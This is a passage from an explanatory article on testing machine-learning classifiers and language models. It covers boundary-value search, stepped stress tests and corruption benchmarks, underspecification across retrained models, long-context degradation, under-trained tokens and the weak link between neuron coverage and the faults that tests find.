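| 68.75 | missed | 68.75 and 75 | 0.16 |
| 71.875 | detected | 68.75 and 71.875 | 0.32 |
| 70.3125 | detected | 68.75 and 70.3125 | 0.64 |

After *n* halvings the gap is 50/2<sup>*n*</sup> metres, so ten halvings locate the switch to within 5 cm. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) proves that if the starting pair is classified differently, the method always ends with a differently classified pair as close together as the tester wants. But there may be other boundaries that the search doesn't find. If the detector also missed this pedestrian between 80 and 85 metres, every result in the table would be the same.

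Zhu and Bayley tried halving, with three ways of choosing the starting pair, on 48 models trained to predict wine quality, whether mushrooms are edible and which customers will leave a bank. On average, they needed about 26 runs of the model to find each boundary pair, and they didn't have to label any data. Changing one feature in one direction found a boundary in only 4% of attempts on the mushroom models, because the prediction usually changes only when at least two features do. The search found no boundaries in two bank models that predicted every customer would stay. These were the least accurate of the bank models, so failing to find a boundary doesn't show that a model works well.

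### Spreading the search along the boundary

When a classifier has several inputs, its decision boundary is a line or surface, and one pair marks only one spot on it. A tester needs pairs from many different parts. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) handles this for ordinary software by grouping similar pairs before showing them to the tester. Dobslaw and Feldt (2024), in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*, build the spread into the search itself:

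1. Pick two classes at random, and one training example from each.
2. Make slight variations of this pair and let an evolutionary search adjust both members to raise the score. Stop when they differ by less than a thousandth of the range of each input.
3. Add the pair to a set of fixed size. Once the set is full, the new pair replaces the most crowded one if this increases the average distance between neighbouring pairs.
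4. Repeat, 2,000 times in their experiments.

They trained decision trees on seven datasets, one artificial and six public, covering subjects such as Titanic passengers, heart patients and irises. For each dataset, they collected sets of 10 and 20 pairs and compared them with sets from the same search without the replacement rule. The rule spread the pairs more widely on all seven datasets. For ten pairs on the iris data, the average distance measure rose from 2.2 to 5.2. Each run took seconds.

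This comparison supports the replacement rule but gives little evidence of the method's value to testers. Dobslaw and Feldt did not ask people whether the inputs were realistic, and they leave to future work whether the pairs help testers. Their search can also measure how far each pair is from the nearest training example on either side of the boundary, which they illustrate on the artificial data. This could be its most useful feature for finding gaps in the data. Where the boundary is far from any training example, the data did little to determine its position, so testers have good reason to look there first.

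### Searching among images

Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, which no camera in normal use would record. A boundary search on images therefore has to change them in ways that keep them realistic.

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, an early tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between correct behaviour and failure. It was applied to handwritten digits and simulated roads. DeepJanus stores each digit as the curves that draw it and each road as a series of points along its centre line. Slightly moving a point that defines a curve or road produces a new digit or road. The tool starts with inputs that the system handles correctly, makes a pair of copies of each one and alters one copy. It scores the system's behaviour on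 each copy, with a positive number for correct behaviour and a negative one for a failure, so a pair straddles the boundary when its scores have opposite signs. The search favours pairs that are close to the boundary, whose members resemble each other, and that differ from the pairs already found.

Riccio and Tonella compared a good and a poor version of each system. The good digit classifier was 99.1% accurate and the poor one 84.3%. For each classifier, they showed people 90 boundary images that it had misclassified. People recognised the intended digit in 69 of the good classifier's images and 82 of the poor one's. Their average confidence in these correct answers, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.5 for the good classifier's images and 1.5 for the poor one's. The good classifier was mostly failing on digits that people also found hard to read.

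The roads provide better evidence about missing training data. The poor steering network was trained on a single wavy road, and the good one on that road plus 30 varied road types. A boundary road counted as valid if its bends met American highway design guidelines. For the poor network, 56 of 229 boundary roads were valid, compared with 1 of 142 for the good one, and that one road met the limit by less than half a foot. So the search found valid roads where the poor network's car left its lane, and their shapes were absent from its training data. DLFuzz, an older tool that alters pixels directly, could not run the driving test, and its results on digits did not separate the good classifier from the poor one.

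Curves and points don't help with photographs, so *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative network, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture resembling its training images. In the type of network used, some layers of the code control overall shape, others texture and others colour. The paper's tool, Mimicry, generates an image of a starting class, such as a 5, and checks that the classifier under test labels it correctly. It takes the class the classifier ranks second, perhaps 6, as the target and generates an example of it. It then blends the two codes layer by layer, adjusting the proportions until the classifier gives both classes nearly equal confidence. The target can change during blending if a different class moves into second place.

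Weißl and colleagues looked for 100 boundary images for each of five datasets, ten per class, and allowed up to 15,000 runs of the classifier per image. They used only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They compared Mimicry with Sinvad, which adds random noise to the codes of a simpler generator, and with DeepJanus on the datasets where it could run. About 20 people per dataset then judged ten images from each tool. An image counted as valid if the person recognised any of the dataset's classes in it. The table gives average percentages.

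| Dataset | Valid, Mimicry | Valid, Sinvad | Valid, DeepJanus | Mimicry images still showing the starting class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 96.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 46.0 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 94.4 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 41.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 86.5 | 67.3 | 79.0 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 80.3 | 58.9 | not applicable | 47.0 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 71.1 | 70.7 | not applicable | 18.8 |

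With only ten images per tool and dataset, small differences mean little, but Mimicry's lead is clear on every dataset except ImageNet. The ImageNet figures in the last column are more worrying, because people saw the starting class in 19% of cases and the target class in 6%, although the search aimed for images on the boundary between the two. The definition of "valid" hides this, since an image can be valid without showing either class.

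### Restricting the generator

A tester can make generated images more realistic by pulling their codes towards the average code. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied the effect of this on boundary search. They replace each code *w* with

*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*)

where *w̄* is the average code. At *ψ* = 1 nothing changes, and at *ψ* = 0.5 every code moves halfway to the average.

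They collected 25 boundary pairs at each setting, and two assessors decided whether each misclassified image was a valid example of its class. On MNIST, 11 of the 25 images were valid with no restriction and 20 were valid at *ψ* = 0.6, but a measure of how much the valid images differed in appearance fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the valid share rose from 52% to 68%, again with some loss of variety. On FashionMNIST, it was already 92%, which left little room for improvement.

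Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering *ψ* step by step for each code, only as far as necessary. On MNIST, this produced 15 valid images from 161 starting codes, compared with 20 from 455 at the fixed setting of 0.6, and the images were more varied than at any fixed setting. It brought no such benefit on CIFAR-10. With 25 images per setting, the best value of *ψ* is uncertain. Lowering *ψ* gives testers more usable images, but it also moves the codes closer to the average, where they produce typical pictures instead of the unusual inputs that may be the reason for testing.

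### When is a boundary in the wrong place?

Even a perfect digit classifier has to switch its prediction somewhere as a 5 gradually changes into a 6. Finding that point doesn't reveal a fault until a test oracle, usually a person, decides which digit each image shows. Dobslaw and Feldt's search ignores whether the predictions are correct and leaves this decision to the tester. An image halfway between two digits may have no correct label.

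The decision is much easier if the tester varies something that cannot change the correct output. Fog doesn't remove a pedestrian from the road, so the switch at 70 metres is a failure if the developer has approved the detector down to 50 metres. A car should stay in its lane on any road that meets the guidelines. Searches of this kind find failures directly, while blending one class into another mostly finds inputs whose correct class people could dispute.

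A boundary can be suspicious just because it exists. Dobslaw and Feldt suggest using their method to look for unintended boundaries. They mention earlier work on a body-mass-index program that showed switches between categories that should not be neighbours. For example, a direct switch from "underweight" to "obese" would be wrong wherever it occurred.

### Errors made with high confidence

Mimicry searches for images on which the classifier is nearly undecided, so it can miss errors the classifier makes with high confidence. A detector might report "no person" with 99% confidence for someone in a mascot costume, and keep doing so when the costume, light or distance changes a little. The search would then find no boundary near that image.

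Low confidence is still a useful sign of error. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares ways of sorting unlabelled test inputs so that likely errors come first. Across six datasets, simple confidence measures had average ranks between 5.8 and 8.3, while methods designed for the purpose ranged from 5.8 to 10.7. But *FAST* (2024) points out that methods based on uncertainty concentrate on inputs near the decision boundary and overlook confident errors, which can be the most troublesome in practice.

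High confidence on unfamiliar inputs comes partly from how common networks work. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes a ReLU network's confidence approach 100%, under a mild condition that ordinary trained networks should meet. These networks are built from units that output zero for a negative number and leave a positive one unchanged. They divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the class scores are a linear function of the input. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the two highest scores almost always keeps growing. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−gap</sup>), so a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap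 of 10 gives 99.995%.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues still found the problem in their experiments. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 83% on noise. When they searched near the noise images for inputs that made the network more confident, the average rose to about 100%.

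They then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them. This did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, average confidence stayed at 76%. A rare street scene has much more in common with ordinary street scenes than with noise, so the CIFAR-100 result is probably the better guide to how this training would affect a pedestrian detector.

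Later fixes came with mathematical guarantees. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) traces the problem to relying on a single set of trained weights, and accounts for uncertainty about the weights instead. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) shows that confidence then levels off below 100% but need not fall to an even split between classes, and extends the network to correct this. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) adds a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the combined classifier becomes less confident as inputs move away from the training data. The method also limits confidence in small neighbourhoods around particular unfamiliar examples. If a model's confidence fell reliably on every unfamiliar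 input, a search for low confidence would find many more of its errors. However, the guarantees about distance concern inputs extremely far from the training data, and someone in a mascot costume on an ordinary street may not be far from it.

### Which missing inputs can the search reach?

Boundary search works best when the missing input is an extreme value of a known factor. In the fog example, the training images stopped at a visibility of 100 metres, and the tester found the failure at 70 metres by varying only the visibility. The tester still has to produce realistic images at each visibility and repeat the search for many pedestrians, because the system's output changes at a different visibility for each one.

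The search can also reach some combinations absent from the training data, because DeepJanus changes many points of a road and Mimicry blends shape, texture and colour. But neither works through a list of combinations. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026), in *TOPOMAP*, warn that tools which perturb inputs until something fails may concentrate on one promising region and neglect others that are harder to reach. A tester who cares about distant people lying down on foggy nights would do better to choose that combination with combinatorial testing and start a search from it than to rely on a general search to find it.

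Tests can't cover a factor that nobody listed unless the generator happens to vary it. DeepJanus used only flat roads and clear weather, so no number of runs could have shown that the car left its lane on a hill or in fog. Learned generators produce a wider range of inputs, but that range comes from their training data. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes their output as new inputs from the same distribution as that data. If the data contain no mascots, a search using such a generator is unlikely to produce one.

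## What do stress tests show about a learned system?

In a stress test, the tester makes conditions steadily worse and records how performance falls, whereas a boundary search looks for the point where an output switches. For learned systems, the term "stress test" has two meanings. The first is overloading the service that runs the model, as with the booking site described earlier, and measuring delays and memory use. With language models, the length of each request matters as well as the number of requests. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* found, in a 2026 comparison of input lengths, that response times rose steeply and non-linearly as inputs grew to 15,000 words, because memory speed became the bottleneck. The second meaning is making the inputs harder, which testers also need to do because a service can answer promptly under any load and still give wrong answers.

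### Raising the difficulty in steps

The tester takes inputs with known labels and applies one kind of damage at several strengths. For a camera this could be fog, blur or sensor noise, and for a system that reads instruments it could be measurements pushed towards the ends of their range. The damage must leave the correct answer unchanged so that the original labels can be reused.

Plotting performance against strength gives a curve. Suppose two pedestrian detectors find these percentages of pedestrians:

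| Visibility | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clear | 98 | 98 |
| 200 m | 94 | 98 |
| 100 m | 88 | 97 |
| 70 m | 80 | 91 |
| 50 m | 70 | 46 |

Both detectors average 86%. Detector B is better for a fleet that stops driving when visibility falls below 100 metres, but worse for one that drives down to 50. The tester can also see from Detector B's sudden drop between 70 and 50 metres where to add more measurements. The average shows none of this, and it would change if the tester had picked other distances.

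Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this method into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies changes such as pixelation and simulated snow to ImageNet photographs at increasing strengths. They found almost no difference in relative robustness between AlexNet, an early deep network, and the later, more accurate ResNet.

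Recent models have different weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, under 133 conditions. These were 42 kinds of damage to the picture, each at three strengths, and seven all-or-nothing changes, such as turning it upside down. The main comparison covers nine downloadable models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, but not the leading closed models.

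How bad a picture looked was a poor guide to how much the models' scores fell. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, the strongest darkening lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the mildest "glass blur", which a person would hardly mind, lowered them by 8.1. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the low-strength conditions lowered the score by a point or less, but every model lost between 26 and 34 points in its worst condition. "Low" and "high" are therefore only comparable within one kind of damage, and a tester who skips the mild settings may miss a serious failure.

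Saxena and colleagues also ran the questions without pictures as a control. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88% of the MMBench questions correctly with pictures and 40% without. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder reasoning questions, it scored 31.5% with pictures and 24.4% without, and damaging the pictures slightly raised its average score. That increase is weak evidence of robust vision, since the model made little use of the pictures even when they were undamaged.

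Accuracy can also stay level while a model becomes less reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, applied 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths and compared the models' confidence as well as their answers. A model may keep the same answer but become less confident in it, or its accuracy may rise because some wrong answers become correct by chance. Testers can detect both changes by tracking the model's answer and confidence for each image across all five strengths.

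A model may cope with blur because it saw many blurred images in training, as with CLIP and sketches. *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark intended to be out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data.

### Models with the same score that behave differently

Stress tests can also show how much of a model's behaviour the training data did not determine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

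They illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model. Let *β* be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D* the average number of days a person is infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives 0.2 per day, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the epidemic's peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

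A neural network has millions of adjustable weights, which leaves far more room for this. D'Amour and colleagues retrained several practical systems many times on the same data, in most cases changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. They then compared how much the models differed on held-out data with how much they differed under stress. In the table, ± marks one standard deviation.

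| System | Models | Held-out result | Result under stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 50 | 75.9% ± 0.1 correct | pixelated images: 19.7% ± 2.4 correct |
| BiT, photographs (larger model, more data) | 30 | 86.2% ± 0.1 correct | altered contrast: 46.2% ± 1.9 correct |
| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | 0.87 to 0.90 correlation with human ratings | correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |
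| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | the same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The BERT stress tests measured how much each language model relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. Some of the 100 models relied on them much more than others, although their ordinary accuracy was nearly the same.

The spread varied across tests, and under changed brightness the standard deviation for the ResNets was only 0.3 points. But models with similar average accuracy can make different errors. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings, the ResNets' accuracies were also close (25.9% ± 0.2), yet pairs of them disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same classes.

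D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine:

- Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set.
- Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more on some skin types than overall, but the difference looked systematic for only one type, and the team treats this result as exploratory.
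- Fifteen models for predicting kidney injury did worse, and differed more, after the team shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. In two networks that differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that changed were different ones.
- A thousand genetic predictors of eye pressure, which differed in their choice among closely correlated genetic variants, did about equally well on British test data. Those results barely predicted their performance on people outside that group (rank correlation 0.135).

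These tests are informative even if real inputs never look like the damaged ones. When fifty models with the same held-out score differ by several points on pixelated images because of their random seeds, the data and training procedure cannot have fully determined how a model handles pixelation. The developer then has good reason to doubt that training determined the model's behaviour on other unfamiliar inputs, although the 19.7% is not an estimate of accuracy in service. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that a stress result applies only to the trained model tested, not to every model of the same design. A developer who retrains a detector therefore has to repeat the tests, and can use them to choose between models with equal held-out scores.

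Retrained models can all learn the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are right. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so retraining with another seed would probably have produced the same fault.

### Does robustness to one stress carry over to another?

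If robustness to one kind of damage carried over to others, a tester could try a few kinds and draw conclusions about the rest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* examined this in 2020 by comparing artificial changes with natural test sets such as ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues cite it among the evidence that larger models trained on more data do better on many stress tests, roughly in line with their gains in ordinary accuracy. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to small changes chosen to mislead it.

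Among equally accurate models, there is little sign that doing well on one stress test carries over to others. D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen language stress tests on 100 BERT models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Results on different tests were mostly only weakly correlated. The main exceptions were pairs of tests that applied the same change to different kinds of text, where the correlation reached 0.8. For the ResNets, the team found no clear correlation between results on one kind of image damage and results on another.

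These findings are compatible. A model that is better in general tends to do better under most kinds of stress, but among models with the same ordinary score, doing well on noisy inputs is only weak evidence of doing well on blurred ones.

The 2026 results also suggest that robustness doesn't reliably transfer between corruptions, models or tasks. Saxena and colleagues found that their models often handled heavy noise and compression but did badly on resized or warped images, and that the weak points differed between model families. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, since the worst loss on MMBench was 29.4 points for the largest Qwen3-VL model and 26.3 for the smallest. The effect of a corruption also varied by task. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro.

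### Very long inputs

Input length is an easy stress to apply to a language model in steps. The tester asks the same kind of question with more and more text around it. Many current models accept 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or about as much text as a novel.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the median loss of accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points, and one model lost nothing. Many models also became more likely to invent answers about things not in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 42% to 54%.

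A longer document gives the model more text to search and more distracting material, so this comparison alone can't show that length itself is the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests five models on four tasks and concludes that performance can fall with length even when the model retrieves everything relevant and the distracting material is removed.

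Two measurements also don't show the shape of the curve. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a model that held steady up to a critical length, after which its F1 score (here a rating of answers from 0 to 1) dropped sharply from about 0.55 to 0.3. A tester who had stopped just short of that length would have reported a robust model. The paper attributes the drop to models adapting mainly to short and medium inputs. If so, training poorly covers the extreme values of a known factor, length, and stress tests reach this kind of gap most easily.

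### Searching a whole vocabulary

Individual tokens can also be missing from training. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build it separately from the model, by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together in a smaller dataset. If that dataset differs from the model's training data, the vocabulary can contain under-trained tokens, which hardly ever appeared in that training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some GPT models behave erratically.

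Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens by going through the whole vocabulary:

1. They set aside tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text, and fragments of characters that they couldn't put into a prompt.
2. They ranked the remaining tokens by how untrained they looked. A model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. In most models, training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs, apart from a routine step that shrinks the weights. The vector of an unused token therefore stays short or shrinks towards zero.
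3. They took the most suspicious 2% and prompted the model with repetitive text that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

Some models use the same vectors for input and output, which makes length less useful in the second step. For these, Land and Bartolo averaged the output vectors of tokens known to be unused. With *u* as this average and *e* as a token's own vector, they computed

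1 − (*e* · *u*) ÷ (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

which is near zero when the two vectors point in the same direction, as those of unused tokens tend to.

They checked the shortcut on OLMo, a model for which they could count how often each token occurred in training. The rankings followed those counts closely. Prompting OLMo with all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Prompting it with only the top 2% of the ranking would have found 175 of these, or 92%.

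Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed cases, while GPT-J, which reused the tokenizer of the older GPT-2, had 200. A single file could cause the problem. A list of Wordle solutions had put Swiss German dialect words into the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for writing code.

Testing every token in a language model's vocabulary comes unusually close to being a complete search for inputs missing from training, because the vocabulary is finite and already listed. The outputs are also easy to check. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) asks the model to repeat a string, so the correct answer is the string itself.

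Later searches found many more tokens that models mishandle, often called glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had ten models repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task for 29,451 of its 248,320 tokens, and failed to repeat 16,884, or 6.8%. The ten models each failed to repeat between 6.8% and 9.6% of their tokens. These figures are higher than Land and Bartolo's partly because the criterion is looser, with one inexact repetition counting as a failure. Many of the tokens may have occurred often in training, so failing the test doesn't prove that a token was missing from the training data.

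A complete list of faulty tokens also makes repairs possible. Tang and colleagues replaced each faulty token with a sequence of non-faulty tokens that spells the same text. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average and left the handling of all others unchanged.

The ranking method needs access to the model's weights, but testers can sometimes use an open model in place of a closed one. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examined OpenAI's downloadable GPT-oss, which shares its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-5. About 936 tokens, most of them reserved markers or fragments of characters, had very short vectors and had probably never occurred in training. Finke also asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". Some odd tokens, including Abkhaz ones, had unusually long vectors, so a search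 for short vectors would have missed them.

Developers could run such checks routinely, but *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) notes that under-trained tokens are still seldom identified. Even a perfect check of single tokens would cover only a small part of what users can type. Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary allows about 62 billion ordered pairs, and longer sequences quickly become too numerous to list. A single-token check would also have missed the short phrase of ordinary words that, according to users in the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, often made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 respond very strangely.

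### People choose what to stress

Outside cases like the vocabulary, someone has to choose which kinds of damage to test. ImageNet-C contains several kinds of noise and blur but no rotations, so a team that relied on it would not have learned how its model handles upside-down pictures. Saxena and colleagues found that turning pictures upside down did more harm on MMBench than 39 of the 42 kinds of damage at full strength.

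D'Amour and colleagues say that designing stress tests to cover the likely failures is a major challenge and requires knowledge of the particular application. Passing a test is evidence only about the kinds of damage the team tried. Even for those, developers can only infer that the system handles strengths between the tested ones, unless a proof covers the whole range. Benchmarks also usually apply one kind of damage at a time, which leaves out combinations such as a distant person lying down on a foggy night. A pedestrian detector could pass tests with fog, blur, noise and darkness without giving its developers any evidence about how it handles a person in a mascot costume.

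## Does high test coverage mean that rare inputs were tried?

Coverage is the share of listed items that the tests exercise. For ordinary software, the items are usually pieces of code, so 60% coverage means that 40% of the code never ran during testing. Teams that test learned systems would like a similar figure to find what they have missed and decide when to stop. They can list parts of the network or the conditions in which the system will work. High coverage shows only that the tests reached most of the items on the list, so it is evidence that rare inputs were tried only if the list includes them.

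### Counting neurons

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons (the network's small computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

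DeepGauge, a later set of measures, includes neuron boundary coverage, which is closer to boundary testing. The tester runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. A network with *N* neurons has 2*N* such limits, and neuron boundary coverage is the share of them that at least one test crosses.

Here are both measures for a network of four neurons and two test images, with a threshold of 0.5:

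| Neuron | Range in training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Above 0.5 in any test? | Outside the training range? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0 to 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| B | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| C | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | yes | yes, above |
| D | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | no | no |

Neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%, and neuron boundary coverage is 1/8, or 12.5%. If a third, ordinary image raises neuron D to 0.6, neuron coverage reaches 100% while neuron boundary coverage stays at 12.5%. Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, only neuron C counts, and neuron coverage is 25%.

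Neuron boundary coverage is the better sign of unfamiliar inputs, since neuron C has produced an output that no training image produced. But random noise can also push neurons out of range, and a rare input can leave every neuron within its usual range. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network that separates cars from faces, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to red. Few photographs show a red nose, so ordinary testing would probably never reveal that the network mistakes a clown for a car. Neuron coverage doesn't help, because it counts each neuron separately. A red car and an ordinary face already cover both neurons, so adding the clown doesn't change the coverage figure.

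### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

DeepXplore, an early test generator, alters images both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement replaces a test oracle, because if two networks steer in opposite directions, at least one must be wrong. Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to find thousands of errors in 15 models. One steering network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

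These errors don't show that activating more neurons helped, because the search pursued both goals at once. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples. High coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs were enough for nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports that undiscovered failures remained.

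In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues compared the neuron coverage of test sets with how often their images fooled the network. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activity in more neurons. They used these methods to make 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in all, for eight networks that read digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and how often the images fooled the network, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Coverage was also negatively correlated with the naturalness of the images in 44 of 64 results.

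The "defects" in this experiment were successful adversarial attacks, so it provides little evidence of how well coverage predicts failures on rare natural inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. Their warning seems justified, since a tester who tries to raise coverage may well produce stranger images and find fewer errors.

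Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared subsets of test inputs and found that coverage, including neuron boundary coverage, was not a good indicator of how many faults a subset would reveal. It also examined surprise coverage, which compares the pattern of neuron outputs with the patterns from training and could in principle detect inputs unlike the training data. The version based on distance from the training patterns had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any dataset or model tested.

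One of the two main defences of coverage is that it finds different faults. The replication study *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven tests found fewer defects than gradient-based ones, which use the network's error calculation to decide how to alter an input. But retraining on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so a team with time for both methods has some reason to use both.

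The other reply is that testers need a better measure. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that neuron criteria correlate only weakly with the quality of a test set. They propose measuring how widely the outputs of a whole layer of neurons vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

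Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the final value then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 62.5 if the fives run first and 100 if the tens run first. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the measure by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing, though Kim and colleagues agree that it could still guide a program that generates tests.

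After eight years of this work, researchers have not settled how coverage relates to finding faults. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and lists the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the open challenges. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that anyone tried a rare input.

Neuron boundary coverage is hard to compute for language models because testers would have to run the entire training set through a network with billions of weights. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well safety tests cover a small number of concepts extracted from the model's internal responses to a chosen set of harmful prompts. It may therefore overlook kinds of harm that are missing from those prompts.

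### Counting combinations of conditions

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider neural coverage weak evidence that a whole system is safe. They would rather measure whether the tests have exercised the relevant objects, relations and hazards. People can read a list of these and notice what is missing, which they can't do with a list of neurons.

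The pedestrian detector has four listed factors (light, weather, posture and distance) with three values each, which gives 54 pairs of values. Suppose the developer labels every training image with its four values and finds 46 of these pairs. All 12 single values occur in the data, so a count of single values would show 100% coverage. The eight missing pairs can each become a test:

| Missing pair | A scene in which only this pair is new |
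| --- | --- |
| night and fog | standing, near |
| dusk and fog | standing, near |
| night and lying | clear, near |
| fog and lying | day, near |
| rain and lying | day, near |
| fog and far | day, standing |
| lying and far | day, clear |
| crouching and far | day, clear |

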